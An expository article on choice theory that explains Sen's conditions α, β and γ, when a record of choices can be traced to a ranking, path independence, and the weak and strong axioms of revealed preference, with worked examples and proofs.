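# Contraction and expansion consistency of choice: Sen's conditions α, β and γ and when choices reveal a ranking

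## Choice functions, rankings and the three conditions

In economics and decision theory, a choice function records what someone would choose from each set of options they might face. Economists usually assume that these choices come from a ranking, meaning that the person orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with some ties, and takes the best available. Nobody can see the ranking, but we can compare what the person takes from a small set with what they take from a larger one, and some patterns in those comparisons rule a ranking out. Amartya Sen, an economist and philosopher, named three conditions on such comparisons α, β and γ (alpha, beta and gamma).

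### Menus and choice functions

A menu is a nonempty set of options offered together. S and T denote menus, and x, y and z denote options. A choice function C assigns to each menu S a nonempty set C(S) of options in S that the chooser may choose. In an example from Dean's *A Representation Theorem for Utility Maximization*, someone takes Jaffa Cakes when the alternative is a Kit Kat, so C({Jaffa Cakes, Kit Kat}) = {Jaffa Cakes}.

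Under this notation, the chooser is assumed to always take something, so if walking away is possible, "nothing" must be an option on the menu. C(S) is also assumed to depend only on what is in S. As Dean points out, this excludes any influence from the order of presentation, a reference point, or how long the person has to think.

The theory also tends to assume a full domain, meaning that C covers every nonempty finite menu. With n options there are 2ⁿ − 1 menus, which is 15 for four options, 1,023 for ten, and more than a million for twenty. No one has observed a person choosing from that many menus, so a choice function on a full domain is mostly a set of claims about what the person would choose.

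The set C(S) can contain several options, even though the person finally takes only one. In the entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these are the options that a deliberating agent has not ruled out. *Rational choice* similarly describes them as the options the person would be prepared to take when allowed to take exactly one. The person then picks one of them by some other method, and Cantone, Giarlotta and Watson (2017), in *The Satisfiability Problem for Boolean Set Theory with a Choice Correspondence*, suggest flipping a coin.

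Letting C(S) contain several options is reasonable, but it makes the data awkward to collect. Suppose you eat at the same cafeteria every day and have the burrito on Monday, the pasta on Tuesday and the sushi on Wednesday. Border (2012), in *Introductory Notes on Preference and Rational Choice*, asks whether an observer should conclude that you chose the set {burrito, pasta, sushi} or that you chose one thing, that sequence of lunches. In a laboratory, the experimenter can ask people to strike out the options they reject and treat the rest as C(S), but an observer in a shop or polling station can't.

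Recording only the option a person takes causes a problem however we interpret it, as Dean (2015) explains in *Choice, Preferences and Utility*. If we treat the recorded option as *one of* the best, every possible record fits the theory, because the person might be indifferent between everything. If we treat it as the *only* best option, someone who doesn't care about the color of a screwdriver's handle, and takes a red one today and a blue one tomorrow, counts as inconsistent. Letting C(S) hold several options avoids both problems but requires data that are hard to get.

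### Rankings, and choices that come from them

A ranking is a special kind of relation. The notation x R y means that x stands in the relation R to y. The main example is "x is at least as good as y".

R is *complete* if, for any two options, at least one stands in R to the other. Among family relations, which Border uses as examples, "was born no later than" is complete, since of any two people one was born no later than the other. "Is a sibling of" is not complete, because many pairs of people are not siblings. Completeness is a strong assumption about preferences. Offered a vacation in Cork or in Ayr, Border may have no feeling about how the two compare, which is different from feeling that they are equally good.

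R is *transitive* if x R y and y R z together imply x R z. "Is an ancestor of" is transitive, but "is the mother of" is not, because your mother's mother is not your mother. A relation can be complete without being transitive. In rock-paper-scissors, "beats or draws with" is complete because, for any two throws, at least one beats or draws with the other. It is not transitive, because rock beats scissors and scissors beats paper, but rock does not beat or draw with paper.

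An *ordering*, or ranking, is a relation that is both complete and transitive, such as "was born no later than". An ordering can have ties, as when two people were born at the same moment. If x R y holds and y R x does not, x is strictly better than y. If both hold, the chooser is indifferent between them.

Choices are *rationalizable* when some relation R exists such that C(S) is always the set of options in S that stand in R to every option in S. In symbols:

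C(S) = {x ∈ S : x R y for every y ∈ S}.

In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference*, Gray gives a ranking of dishes with vegetarian first, lamb and chicken tied for second, and beef last. A diner who follows this ranking makes these choices, among others.

| Menu | What the diner may choose |
|---|---|
| lamb, chicken | lamb, chicken |
| lamb, beef | lamb |
| lamb, chicken, beef | lamb, chicken |
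| vegetarian, lamb, chicken, beef | vegetarian |

Some records of choice cannot be rationalized by any relation. Gray also describes a customer at a shawarma counter who is offered vegetarian, chicken and lamb, and orders chicken. When the server says the lamb has run out, the customer switches to vegetarian. Suppose some relation R rationalized both orders. Since the customer chose chicken from the first menu, chicken must stand in R to everything on it, including vegetarian and chicken itself. The second menu contains only those two, so chicken should be among the choices from it too, but the customer turned it down.

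"Rationalizable" is a technical word, and it can apply to choices that most people would call irrational. Border imagines someone with a great fear of odd numbers, who prefers $2 to $1,001 and $1,001 to $1. This person takes $1,001 when the alternative is $1, and then takes $2 when all three sums are available. The person's ranking of the three sums rationalizes both choices.

The definition also leaves room for relations that are not rankings. On a full domain R has to be complete, because the chooser takes something from every two-option menu {x, y}, and so x R y or y R x must hold. But nothing in the definition makes R transitive. (Some writers, Cantone and colleagues among them, define rationalizability by asking that C(S) contain the options that nothing in S strictly beats. On a full domain this comes to the same thing: just let x R y mean that y does not strictly beat x.)

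### α, β and γ

**α (contraction consistency).** An option chosen from a menu is also chosen from every smaller menu that contains it.

If x ∈ S ⊆ T and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S).

Sen illustrates α with an example from sport in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). If the world champion in some game is a Pakistani, then that player must also be a champion of Pakistan. Here the world is the large menu T and Pakistan is the smaller menu S. In Gray's wording, taking away other options cannot turn a winner into a loser. The shawarma customer breaks α by choosing chicken from the menu of three but rejecting it from the menu of two. In Cantone and colleagues' equivalent version, every option rejected from a menu is still rejected when the menu grows.

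**β.** If two options are both chosen from a menu, then in any larger menu either both are chosen or neither is.

If x, y ∈ C(S) and S ⊆ T, then x ∈ C(T) if and only if y ∈ C(T).

In Sen's example, β requires that if one of Pakistan's joint champions is a world champion, then all of them are. The joint champions can still lose the world title to a foreigner, provided none of them shares it. The diner in the table treats lamb and chicken this way. The two dishes tie, both are still chosen when beef is added, and neither is chosen when the vegetarian dish is added.

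Gray illustrates a violation of β with a television shop. An expensive Sony and an LG are the joint top sellers, but when the shop adds a second Sony, the expensive Sony becomes the sole top seller. This violates β because adding an option broke the tie between the original two while one of them remained a top seller. A chooser who always settles on exactly one option satisfies β trivially, because such a chooser never has ties to break.

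**γ (expansion consistency).** An option chosen from each of several menus is also chosen from their union. For two menus:

If x ∈ C(S) and x ∈ C(T), then x ∈ C(S ∪ T).

Suppose a left-handed Pakistani player is a champion in both a tournament for Pakistani players and a tournament for left-handed players. By γ, that player must also be a champion in a tournament open to everyone who is Pakistani or left-handed. Everyone in the combined tournament was eligible for at least one of the two in which the player was already a champion. Applied to menus of two options, γ implies that an option among those chosen against each rival separately must also be among those chosen when all the rivals are available together.

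Some authors, including Cantone and colleagues, state γ for two menus, and others state it for any number. On a full domain, the two versions are equivalent for finitely many menus. If x is chosen from S₁, S₂ and S₃, the two-menu version implies that x is chosen from S₁ ∪ S₂, and applying it again adds S₃. Repeating this step covers any larger collection of menus whose union is finite, since a finite menu contains only finitely many others. The argument requires the intermediate unions to be in the record. Suppose the record covers only {x, y}, {x, z}, {x, w} and {x, y, z, w}, and x is among the choices from each pair but not from the menu of four. This violates the any-number version but not the two-menu version, because the union of any two of these pairs is a menu of three, which the record doesn't include.

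Dean sums up α as going "from large to small" and β as going "from small to large". To apply β, we must know that two options are both chosen from the small menu and whether one of them is chosen from the large menu. γ also goes from small to large, but it requires only that the same option be chosen from each of several smaller menus that together make up the large one.

### Where the conditions and their names come from

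The theory grew out of the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 attempt to rebuild the theory of consumer demand without "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in Bossert and Suzumura, *Consistency, Choice and Rationality*, 2009). Samuelson wanted to start from what a consumer actually buys at given prices and income. The menus were therefore budget sets, each containing every bundle of goods the consumer could afford, and the main assumption was the weak axiom of revealed preference, a consistency condition on purchases. The idea had precursors, and the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen traced it back to Vilfredo Pareto, but Bossert and Suzumura credit Samuelson with the first proper analysis.

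Budget sets are awkward menus for studying whether choices reveal a ranking, because when goods are divisible, a budget set contains infinitely many bundles, so no one ever chooses between just two. In 1959 Kenneth Arrow proposed letting the choice function cover all finite menus, which made the theory much simpler. He also found a single condition that holds exactly when the choices come from a ranking. In *Choice Functions and Revealed Preference* (1971), Sen then worked out what weaker conditions imply, separately and together.

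α is older than its name. John Nash used a version of it in 1950 in a theory of bargaining: if two people would settle on a certain deal, and some of the *other* possible deals become unavailable, they should still settle on that one. Herman Chernoff used it in 1954 for choosing between statistical procedures, and for this reason some authors call it Chernoff's condition.

Others, including Dean, call α "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which has caused a good deal of confusion because Arrow had already given that name to a different condition in the theory of voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* entry explains that this theory is about how a group can get from its members' preferences to a coherent collective preference. Arrow's condition keeps the options fixed and varies the voters' preferences. If every voter compares x with y in the same way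 as before, the group must too, whatever the voters now think of z. α instead keeps the chooser's attitudes fixed and varies the menu.

A voting rule can break Arrow's condition while its choices satisfy α. Suppose five voters rank x, y and z, and each ranking gives two points to its top candidate, one to the middle candidate and none to the last. Three voters have the order x, y, z, and two have y, z, x, so y gets 7 points, x gets 6 and z gets 2. Now the two voters change their order to y, x, z. They still put y above x, but x now has 8 points to y's 7. This breaks Arrow's condition, because the group's ranking of x and y has changed although no voter's has. α still holds if the group keeps each candidate's total from the full vote and picks from any menu the candidate with the most points. With either set of rankings, the group's choices then follow a fixed order by points, so dropping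 a losing candidate from the menu never changes the winner.

Arrow contributed to the confusion. He introduced the voting condition in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) and motivated it with an example in which a candidate dies after the votes are cast, which changes the menu.

A ranking is in the chooser's head (or in a committee's table of points), while α, β and γ concern only the record of choices. The problem is to determine which of these conditions guarantee that a ranking lies behind the record. Brandt and Harrenstein (2009), in *Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability*, report Sen's answer for relations in general, which is that some relation rationalizes the choices if and only if they satisfy both α and γ, but such a relation may not be transitive.

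## Choosers with one ranking, with coarse discrimination and with two rankings

Choices can satisfy α without coming from a ranking. The three people below all satisfy α, but only one of them chooses from a ranking. There are three options, x, y and z, and the domain is full, so each person chooses from every non-empty menu. We write xy for the menu {x, y}.

- A diner likes lamb (x) and chicken (y) equally, and likes both better than beef (z).
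- A coffee drinker likes sugar but cannot taste a difference of less than a gram. The cups contain 4 grams (x), 4.6 grams (y) and 5.2 grams (z).
- A renter cares about price and size, has not settled which matters more, and will take any apartment that is either the cheapest or the biggest on offer. Apartment x costs $1,000 a month and has 40 square meters, y costs $2,000 and has 80, and z costs $1,900 and has 45.

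| Menu | Diner | Coffee drinker | Renter |
|---|---|---|---|
| xy | x, y | x, y | x, y |
| xz | x | z | x, z |
| yz | y | y, z | y, z |
| xyz | x, y | y, z | x, y |

A chooser satisfies α if each option in the bottom row of their column also appears in the rows for the two pairs that contain it. The renter's x, for instance, appears in the rows for xy and xz. All three choosers satisfy α.

### The diner: α and β give a ranking

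The diner's choices also satisfy β, which together with α is enough for a ranking. On a full domain, choices satisfy α and β if and only if some ordering rationalizes them. *Weak Pseudo-Rationalizability* (Stewart 2020) cites a 1977 paper by Sen for the theorem in this form, but Arrow proved an equivalent result in 1959.

If an ordering R rationalizes the choices, they satisfy α and β. An option that is at least as good as everything in a menu is also at least as good as everything in any subset that includes it, so α holds. For β, suppose x and y are both chosen from S, and x is also chosen from a larger menu T that contains S. Then y is at least as good as x, and x is at least as good as everything in T. By transitivity, y is at least as good as everything in T, so y is also chosen from T.

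To prove the other direction, we have to build a ranking from choices alone. Let x R y mean that x is among the choices from xy. We need to show that R is complete and transitive, and that it reproduces every choice.

Completeness is immediate. C(xy) is never empty, so x R y or y R x.

For transitivity, suppose x R y and y R z. To show that x R z, we consider which options are chosen from xyz. At least one must be chosen.

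- If y is among them, then by α it is also among the choices from xy. So is x, because x R y. Since x and y are both choices from xy, β keeps them together in the larger menu, and x is among the choices from xyz as well.
- If z is among them, then by α it is also among the choices from yz. So is y, because y R z. By β, y is then among the choices from xyz, and the argument for y applies.
- If x is among them, there is nothing to show.

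So x is among the choices from xyz in every case. α then implies that x is among the choices from xz, which is what x R z means.

We still have to show that C(S) is always the set of options x in S such that x R y for every y in S. If x is among the choices from S, then by α it is also among the choices from each pair {x, y} with y in S, so x R y. Conversely, suppose x R y for every y in S. Some option w is among the choices from S. If w is x, then x is among the choices from S. If not, w is among the choices from {x, w} by α, and so is x because x R w. By β, x is then also among the choices from S.

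The ranking is also unique. Any relation that rationalizes the choices must match those made from pairs, so it holds between x and y exactly when x is among the choices from xy.

Arrow's condition of 1959 packs α and β into one line:

If S ⊆ T and S ∩ C(T) is nonempty, then C(S) = S ∩ C(T).

In words, if a menu shrinks but still contains some of the options chosen before, the chooser now chooses exactly those options. The diner who would take either lamb or chicken from the full menu takes only lamb once the chicken runs out.

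The equation C(S) = S ∩ C(T) combines two inclusions. The first, S ∩ C(T) ⊆ C(S), is α. The second, C(S) ⊆ C(T), follows from α and β together. Suppose x is in S ∩ C(T). By α, x is in C(S). If y is also in C(S), then by β, y is in C(T) because x is. Conversely, Arrow's condition implies β. If x and y are both in C(S) and x is in C(T), then S ∩ C(T) is nonempty, so C(S) = S ∩ C(T), and y is in C(T).

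*Arrovian Independence and the Aggregation of Choice Functions* (Kretz and Puppe, 2025) uses the name β for a different condition, which requires C(S) ⊆ C(T) whenever S ∩ C(T) is nonempty. Without α, this condition is stronger than Sen's β. The shawarma customer, who orders chicken from a menu of three and vegetarian once the lamb is gone, satisfies Sen's β because there are never any ties. But the customer violates the stronger condition, because chicken, the choice from the large menu, is still on the small menu, and the customer chooses vegetarian instead. Anyone who satisfies α satisfies both versions or neither.

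The theorem doesn't include γ because α and β imply it. Together they yield an ordering, and an option that is at least as good as everything in S and everything in T is at least as good as everything in S ∪ T. β alone doesn't imply γ. Suppose the shawarma customer would also order vegetarian when the only alternative is lamb. The customer then chooses vegetarian over each rival separately but not when both are available, which violates γ. β still holds because there are no ties.

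### The coffee drinker: α and γ give a relation

The coffee drinker is a small version of an example from Border, who imagines being indifferent between n and n + 1 micrograms of sugar for every n. Border would not be indifferent between one microgram and ten million, because many differences too small to taste add up to one that anybody would notice.

This breaks β. The cups with 4 and 4.6 grams tie when they are the only two. When the cup with 5.2 grams is added, the drinker rejects the 4-gram cup, which is noticeably less sweet than the new one, but not the 4.6-gram cup. This hardly seems a mistake. Under β, a tie counts as a sign that two options are equally good, but here it only means that the drinker couldn't taste the difference.

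γ survives, however. The 4.6-gram cup is among the choices against each rival and is among the choices from all three, and the same goes for the 5.2-gram cup. The relation behind the choices is "not noticeably less sweet than". It is complete, but it is not transitive: it holds between x and y and between y and z, but not between x and z.

Sen's 1971 theorem covers this case. On a full domain, choices satisfy α and γ if and only if some complete relation without strict cycles rationalizes them. A strict cycle is a loop in which each option is strictly better than the next and the last is strictly better than the first.

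Suppose first that some relation R rationalizes the choices. If an option stands in R to everything in T, it also stands in R to everything in any subset of T, so α holds. If an option stands in R to everything in S and everything in T, it stands in R to everything in S ∪ T, so γ holds. Neither argument requires R to be transitive.

Suppose α and γ hold, and define R from the pairs as before. R is complete for the same reason. If x is among the choices from S, α again gives x R y for every y in S. Conversely, if x R y for every y in S, then x is among the choices from each pair {x, y}. The union of these pairs is S, so by γ x is among the choices from S. The ranking proof used β for this step. *Theory Choice_Functions*, a computer-checked treatment, proves it by starting from the menu {x} and adding the other options one at a time, which works because the menu is finite.

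R cannot contain a strict cycle. If it did, every option in the cycle would be strictly worse than another one in it, and the chooser would have nothing to take from the menu of just those options. For example, the relation "beats or draws with" in rock-paper-scissors picks out nothing from a menu of all three throws. Conversely, any complete relation without strict cycles leaves something to choose from every finite menu. A chooser who starts with any option and keeps moving to a strictly better one never returns to an earlier option, so they must eventually reach one that nothing on the menu is strictly better than.

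Sen's theorem also covers people whose preferences are less orderly than the coffee drinker's. Kretz and Puppe give a relation in which x is strictly better than y and y is strictly better than z, but x and z tie. Someone with these preferences takes x from xy, y from yz, either option from xz, and only x from all three. Here even strict preference is not transitive, but the choices satisfy α and γ.

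The coffee drinker's table can also describe someone who cannot compare some of the options. Border had no feeling about how a vacation in Cork compares with one in Ayr. Let x be Ayr, y Cork, and z Ayr with a free dinner included. The dinner makes z better than x, but it probably doesn't settle how Ayr compares with Cork, so Cork remains incomparable with both. If the traveler takes anything that is not strictly worse than something else on the menu, the choices are exactly the coffee drinker's. As Stewart explains, we can replace every gap in any incomplete relation with indifference without changing the choices.

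Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, argue that choices can nevertheless sometimes distinguish indifference from indecision. One way is to assume that whatever beats one of two equally good options also beats the other. Ayr with dinner beats Ayr but not Cork, so Ayr and Cork can't be equally good, and the traveler must be unable to compare them. But the same reasoning would imply that the coffee drinker can't compare two cups that taste the same. The conclusion depends on the assumption, which the choices can't confirm. The distinction matters in practice because advice on what would make people better off depends on whether they are indifferent or undecided. Gerasimou (2021), in *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences*, studied it in a laboratory experiment on choices that involved no risk.

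### The renter: several rankings and path independence

The renter has two rankings: x, z, y by price (cheapest first) and y, z, x by size (biggest first). In every pair, one apartment is cheaper and the other is bigger, so the two tie. When all three are on offer, z is neither the cheapest nor the biggest, so the renter rejects it.

This breaks γ, because z is among the choices from xz and yz but not from xyz. It also breaks β, because x and z are both chosen from xz, but when y is added x is still chosen and z is not. No relation can rationalize the table, because a relation that got the pairs right would have to hold between z and x and between z and y, and then z would be among the choices from all three. An observer who saw only the choices from pairs would conclude that the renter is indifferent among the apartments.

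Stewart connects this way of choosing with the philosopher Isaac Levi, who argued that when a conflict between someone's values is unresolved, they may use any ranking they haven't ruled out. An option is then admissible if it comes first in at least one of those rankings. This rule need not exclude compromises, which are often what a torn person wants, because a renter who wants one presumably accepts a further ranking that weighs price against size. If that ranking put z first, z would be among the choices from xyz, all options would tie on every menu, and β and γ would hold again. But no fixed rate of exchange between dollars and square meters would put z first among the apartments above. z costs $900 more than x for 5 extra square meters, and y costs $100 more than z for 35 extra square meters. A renter who finds the first trade worthwhile should find the second even more so.

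The renter's choices do satisfy a different condition, path independence, which the economist Charles Plott introduced in 1973:

C(S ∪ T) = C(C(S) ∪ C(T)).

Splitting a menu into two parts, choosing from each, and then choosing among the winners must give the same result as choosing from the whole menu at once. A renter can therefore make a shortlist for each neighborhood and then compare them. The cheapest apartment in the city is also the cheapest in its neighborhood, so it makes a shortlist and is still the cheapest in the final comparison. The same is true of the biggest. No other apartment is chosen, because the city's cheapest and biggest apartments are both in the final comparison. The argument works for any number of rankings, with or without ties.

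Mark Aizerman and Andrei Malishevski proved the converse in 1981. Anyone whose choices from finitely many options are path independent chooses as if they had a list of rankings without ties and accepted whatever tops any of them. They also showed that path independence is equivalent to α plus one more condition, now usually called Aizerman's:

If C(T) ⊆ S ⊆ T, then C(S) ⊆ C(T).

Moulin (1985), in *Choice functions over a finite set*, bases a unified account of choice from one or several preference relations on three properties: α, γ and Aizerman's condition. Aizerman's condition requires that removing rejected options never turns another rejected option into a choice. All three properties hold exactly when a complete relation whose strict part is transitive rationalizes the choices, as is the case for the coffee drinker.

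The choices of a person who prefers x to y and y to z but is indifferent between x and z are not path independent. If this person compares x with y first, keeps x, and then compares it with z, both x and z remain acceptable. If the person compares y with z first, keeps y, and then compares it with x, only x remains. Whoever sets the order of comparison can therefore decide whether z remains acceptable, even though a relation rationalizes the choices. So γ does not imply path independence, and the renter shows that the converse also fails.

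Path independence matters when someone reviews options in stages. Yokote, Hafalir and colleagues (2023) point out that if a firm's choices among contracts are not path independent, the contracts it ends up with may depend on the order of review. The firm may regret offers it turned down, and the person who sets the order can favor particular applicants.

Arrow proved that no voting method can satisfy a few mild-looking requirements if the group's choices must also come from a ranking, so theorists of group choice became interested in conditions weaker than α and β. How much the weakening helps depends on the condition. Kretz and Puppe consider groups that decide whether an option is choosable from a menu solely by their members' verdicts on that question. They show that α and γ still force a dictatorship in this setting, while path independence allows an oligarchy, in which an option is choosable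 whenever any member of a fixed subgroup would choose it.

### How many choice functions satisfy each condition

With three options, a chooser can have any of 3 × 3 × 3 × 7 = 189 choice functions. A menu with one option allows only one choice. Each of the three pairs allows three choices (either option or both), and the menu of all three options allows seven, one for each nonempty set of options.

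| Condition | Choice functions on three options |
|---|---|
| none | 189 |
| α | 49 |
| α and γ | 25 |
| path independence | 22 |
| α and β | 13 |

We can count the 49 choice functions by what is chosen from the menu of three. If only x is chosen, α requires x to be among the choices from xy and xz. That leaves two possible outcomes for each of those pairs and three for yz, which gives 12 choice functions. The same holds for y and z, so there are 36 in all with a single choice from the full menu. If exactly x and y are chosen, xy must be a tie and each of the other pairs has two possible outcomes. That gives 4 choice functions, or 12 over the three ways to pick two options. If all three options are chosen, every pair must tie, which adds 1.

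Under α and γ, the choices from pairs determine all the other choices. There are 27 ways to choose from the three pairs, and excluding the two strict cycles, one in each direction, leaves 25.

The 13 are the rankings of three options. Six have no ties, three have two options tied at the top like the diner's, three have two tied at the bottom, and one has all three tied. Of the other 12 of the 25, six have the coffee drinker's pattern, with one strict preference and two ties, and six have the pattern in which x beats y, y beats z, and x and z tie.

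Path independence allows the 13 rankings, the six choosers like the coffee drinker, and three like the renter, one for each option that could be the neglected compromise.

As options are added, an even smaller share of choice functions comes from a ranking. Four options allow 3⁶ × 7⁴ × 15 choice functions (more than 26 million), and only 75 of them come from a ranking.

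## A shopper observed on only some menus: the revealed-preference axioms

To check α or β, we need someone's choices from two menus, one of which contains the other. Records of real purchases rarely include such pairs, because prices and income change from week to week and the resulting menus often overlap without either containing the other. With the axioms of revealed preference, we can compare choices from any two menus that share at least two options. The axioms use two relations, both defined directly from the recorded choices.

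- x is *revealed at least as good as* y, written x V y, if x is among the choices from some menu that also contains y.
- x is *revealed strictly better than* y, written x P y, if x is among the choices from some menu that also contains y, and y is not.

**WARP (the weak axiom of revealed preference).** If x P y, then y V x does not hold.

The **strong axiom of revealed preference (SARP)** requires that if there is a chain x P … P y, then y V x does not hold.

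The shawarma customer breaks WARP by ordering chicken when vegetarian is available and then vegetarian when chicken is available. SARP implies WARP because a single link counts as a chain.

Samuelson had in mind a consumer who buys exactly one bundle from each budget. When ties are possible, his idea can be read in several ways, which Border compares. The strictest reading forbids x V y and y V x for any two different options, so the diner who likes lamb and chicken equally violates it. The loosest forbids only x P y together with y P x, and even the coffee drinker and the renter satisfy it. WARP as defined here lies in between: the diner satisfies it, but the coffee drinker and the renter don't, because some of their ties break when a third option is added.

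### WARP when every menu is in the record

On a full domain, WARP is equivalent to α and β together.

To see that WARP implies α, suppose x is among the choices from T but not from a smaller menu S that contains x and lies within T. Some other option y is chosen from S, so y P x. But y is also in T, so x V y, and WARP forbids having both. To see that WARP implies β, suppose x and y are both choices from S, but only x is a choice from a larger menu T that contains S. Then x P y by the choice from T and y V x by the choice from S, which WARP also forbids.

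For the converse, suppose α and β hold, but some menu S gives x P y and some menu T gives y V x. Both menus contain x and y, so by α both options are among the choices from the pair xy. Since x is also among the choices from S, β implies that y is too. This contradicts x P y.

WARP implies α and β on any domain, but the converse needs a full domain because its proof uses the choice from {x, y}. Suppose the record contains only two menus, {x, y, z} and {x, y, w}, and the shopper chooses x from the first and y from the second. Neither menu contains the other, so α and β hold trivially, but the choices violate WARP.

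If someone always chooses exactly one option, β holds trivially, so on a full domain α alone is equivalent to WARP. With three options, there are 24 ways to choose exactly one from every menu. Six satisfy α, and these are the ones produced by the six rankings without ties.

Sen showed in 1971 that several other axioms also coincide with WARP on a full domain. Two of them are congruence axioms.

**Weak congruence.** If x V y, and y is among the choices from a menu that contains x, then x is among those choices too.

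**Strong congruence.** The same holds if a chain x V … V y leads from x to y.

WARP, SARP and both congruence axioms each hold exactly when some ordering rationalizes the choices. WARP implies α and β, which together imply that such an ordering exists. Given such an ordering, a chain of V's from x to y means that x is at least as good as y, so x must be chosen whenever y is chosen and x is available. This is strong congruence, and weak congruence is the case of a single link. Weak congruence implies WARP because it rules out choosing y and rejecting x when x V y. SARP also follows from the ordering, since a chain of P's from x to y makes x strictly better than y, so y is never chosen when x is available. *Choice Functions* includes computer-checked proofs that WARP, SARP and weak congruence are equivalent.

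The theorem holds as long as the record includes every menu of two or three options and all the recorded choices satisfy WARP. The pairs make V complete, and the triples make it transitive, as in the proof that α and β yield a ranking. Twenty options form 1,330 menus of two or three, out of more than a million in all.

Junnan He's *A Generalization of Sen's Unification Theorem* (2012) replaces the pairs and triples with menus that an observer is more likely to see. It is enough to have a family of budgets in which every option is chosen from at least one budget, provided the record also covers the union of any two or three of these budgets. Such unions can arise from bulk discounts or when a customer can sign up for either of two phone plans.

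WARP guarantees both that the revealed relation is an ordering and that it fits the choices. *Disentangling Revealed Preference From Rationalization by a Preference* (Schenone 2024) splits WARP into two axioms, one for each guarantee, again on a full domain.

**τ.** If the chooser takes only x from xz, and z is among the choices from yz, then the chooser takes only x from xy.

**ρ.** For any set of options B, x is among the choices from B ∪ {x, y} if and only if x is among the choices from {x, y} and also from B ∪ {x}.

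τ concerns only pairs, and it holds exactly when the relation revealed by the pairs is an ordering. ρ holds exactly when that relation rationalizes every choice, so on a finite full domain it is equivalent to α and γ together. The coffee drinker satisfies ρ but not τ. The renter satisfies τ but not ρ, because the pairs reveal a three-way tie that doesn't fit the choice from all three apartments. Someone who breaks WARP must therefore break τ, ρ or both, and knowing which one tells us whether the trouble is in the comparisons between pairs or in how the person moves from pairs to larger menus.

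### Three pairs and a missing menu

Now suppose we see a shopper choose from only three menus.

| Menu | What the shopper chooses |
|---|---|
| xy | x |
| yz | y |
| xz | z |

The choices satisfy α and β because no menu in the record contains another. They satisfy γ because the union of any two of these menus is xyz, which isn't in the record. They also satisfy WARP, since no two of the menus share more than one option. But no ordering fits the choices, because x would have to rank strictly above y, y above z, and z above x.

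V itself rationalizes these choices, as it does in any record that satisfies WARP. Suppose x V y for every y in a menu, but the chooser rejected x. They must have taken some w instead, so w P x although x V w, which WARP forbids. But WARP doesn't guarantee that V is transitive.

If we offer the shopper all three options, every possible choice breaks α. Choosing x would require x to be among the choices from xz, but the shopper took only z there. Choosing y conflicts in the same way with the choice from xy, and choosing z with the choice from yz. On a full domain, then, α rules out the cycle because the shopper must take something from xyz. SARP rules it out even without that menu, because x P y and y P z form a chain from x to z, and z V x.

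### Budgets with two goods and with three

Consumer theory has the same gap, because no budget set is a menu of just two or three bundles. Samuelson saw early on that WARP might not be enough. According to Bossert and Suzumura, Rose proved in 1958 that WARP makes revealed preference transitive when there are two goods, and Gale showed in 1960 that it doesn't when there are three.

A cycle needs more than two goods. To see why, suppose a shopper spends the whole budget each week on bread and cheese, and three weekly purchases form a cycle. Call the bundles a, b and c, in increasing order of bread, and plot them with bread on the horizontal axis and cheese on the vertical. Let the cycle be a P c, c P b and b P a (the argument for the other direction is similar). Draw a straight line from a to c.

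- If b is on or below this line, the shopper could afford b in the week of buying a, because a and c were both affordable then. So a P b, which together with b P a breaks WARP.
- If b is above the line, look at the week in which the shopper bought c. The budget line that week passes through c and is steep enough to include b, so it must pass above a. The shopper could therefore afford a, so c P a, which together with a P c breaks WARP.

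With a third good, a budget can include one of the other two bundles but not the other. Suppose a shopper has $6 a week to spend on fruit, at these prices per pound.

| Week | Apples | Bananas | Cherries | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2 | $1 | $3 | 3 pounds of apples |
| 2 | $3 | $2 | $1 | 3 pounds of bananas |
| 3 | $1 | $3 | $2 | 3 pounds of cherries |

In the first week, three pounds of bananas would have cost $3, but three pounds of cherries would have cost $9. The apples are therefore revealed strictly better than the bananas but aren't compared with the cherries. The second week puts the bananas above the cherries, and the third puts the cherries above the apples. No two weeks rank the same pair in opposite ways, so WARP holds, but the three rankings form a cycle. Gale's result is stronger than this example because he constructed a rule for what to buy that covers every combination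 of prices and income, satisfies WARP and still isn't transitive.

In 1950 the economist Hendrik Houthakker had already extended Samuelson's axiom from pairs of bundles to chains of any length. He called this condition semi-transitivity, and Samuelson restated it as the strong axiom. Under suitable technical assumptions, a consumer's demand satisfies the strong axiom exactly when it comes from maximizing a utility function. This was awkward because Samuelson had started the theory to get rid of utility. Bossert and Suzumura write that one could regard the result as "a pathetic collapse", though they think people should have expected it.

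A shopper who satisfies only the weak axiom may still have preferences, though not transitive ones. According to *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), anyone who maximizes a complete preference within a budget satisfies a version of WARP, even if the preference isn't transitive. Aguiar, Hjertstrand and Serrano (2019), in *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference*, interpret such a shopper as a coalition of selves, each with its own utility function. Their combined preferences never reverse between two bundles but can cycle among three or more. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock, in *Transitivity of preferences*, identify exactly which prices and incomes allow choices to satisfy WARP but violate SARP. For other prices and incomes, testing for transitivity adds nothing to testing WARP.

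### Any collection of menus

SARP still doesn't guarantee that an ordering fits the choices if the record can contain any menus and choices can tie. Suppose we see the coffee drinker choose only from pairs. The 4-gram cup ties with the 4.6-gram cup, which ties with the 5.2-gram cup, but the drinker takes only the 5.2-gram cup over the 4-gram one. With just one strict preference, there is no chain of strict preferences, so both WARP and SARP hold. But no ordering fits, because the two ties would make the 4-gram and 5.2-gram cups equally good.

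The remedy is to let chains include ties. In 1966 Marcel Richter proved that strong congruence is necessary and sufficient for an ordering to rationalize the choices, whatever menus the record covers. Suzumura later obtained the same result with a version of Houthakker's axiom:

**Houthakker's axiom.** If a chain x V … V y leads from x to y, then y P x does not hold.

The two conditions are equivalent. Strong congruence requires x to be among the choices whenever y is and x is available. Houthakker's axiom requires that nobody take y and reject x. The coffee drinker breaks both, because V leads from the 4-gram cup through the 4.6-gram cup to the 5.2-gram cup, yet the 5.2-gram cup is revealed strictly better than the 4-gram cup.

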